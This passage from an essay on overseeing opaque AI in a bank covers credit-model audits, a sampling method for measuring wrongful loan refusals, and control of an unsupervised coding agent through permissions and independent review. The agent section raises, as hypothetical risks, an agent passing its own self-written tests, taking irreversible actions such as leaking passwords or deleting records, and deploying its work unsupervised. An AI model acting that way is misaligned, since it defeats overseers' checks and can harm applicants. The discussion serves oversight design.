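The bank's overseers need to know which details the model uses, whom the training examples left out and how error rates differ between groups. The law professor Frank Pasquale argues that even if people can't understand a credit model, they can inspect its input data and keep out health records, for example. He suggests that governments could deny some privileges or licences to banks that can't explain their decisions to customers.

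Tests, or proofs if the network is small, can show whether the district affects the estimate. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect, but there is a way to measure them. Suppose the model would refuse 20,000 people a year and the bank lends to 200 of them, picked at random. If 60 default, the default rate for the whole group is probably about 30%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.06,

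or six percentage points. The bank can compare this with the model's estimates. It would lose money on the 60 bad loans, and the borrowers would suffer as well. Kroll warns that extra credit can harm a community if it goes to people who can't repay. The bank could reduce both problems by choosing only small loans or applicants just above the cut-off. The experiment would show whether the model refuses too many people, though not whether Dana was one of them.

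A bank can reverse a refusal if someone with the authority to do so looks at the file again within days, but after Dana has lost the house, the bank can only compensate her.

An opaque model isn't acceptable here if a short list of rules would do nearly as well, because the bank would give up much oversight for little benefit. If the opaque model is clearly better, the case for it is reasonable only when the bank controls the inputs, measures wrongful refusals, tells applicants truthfully what would have changed the result and gives them a prompt second look. Robbins would still reject the model, but rejecting it also does harm if it means refusing more people who would have repaid.

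### An AI agent working alone for a day

Suppose the bank asks an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools, to speed up the program that passes application forms to the loan model. The agent works from nine to five with nobody watching. This resembles the most autonomous level in EASA's classification, at which a system makes and carries out decisions without supervision. The 2024 guidance did not cover that level.

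Robbins's five facts are hard to establish for an agent. Its developer may keep the training data secret, its input is whatever it reads, and its function is whatever the user asks for. In 2019 Robbins excluded general-purpose AI from his scheme and said it was "not even on the horizon". Such systems are now in everyday use, so the bank has to build an envelope from permissions instead. The bank can give the agent a copy of the program and block access to customer records, payments and the internet. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce these limits, and engineers can check that software line by line.

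A stop button is little use when nobody is there to press it, even if the agent is perfectly transparent. Oversight has to come from permissions set before the work and checks made afterwards. The overseer must know what the agent was allowed to access, what it changed, and who wrote the tests that the new program passed, because tests written by the agent itself are not an independent check.

This case is easier than the loan model in one respect. The agent is opaque, but it produces an ordinary program that people can read. Engineers can run last year's 100,000 applications through the old and new versions and investigate every difference. They might find, for instance, that the new version rounds incomes down. Reading the code takes longer. If the agent changed 6,000 lines and a careful reviewer reads 300 an hour, the review takes 20 hours, two and a half times as long as making the changes.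 The bank will be tempted to skip the review, which could let through a fault that appears only on rare forms.

Engineers can undo changes to a copy of the code in seconds, but they can't undo the release of a password, an email to 10,000 customers, or the deletion of records that have no backup. An opaque agent is acceptable for this work if its permissions exclude irreversible actions like these and someone independent checks the program before the bank installs it. The agent should not install its own work unsupervised, because the new program would then handle real applications outside the envelope, and the bank might not discover a mistake until people like Dana had received refusals.
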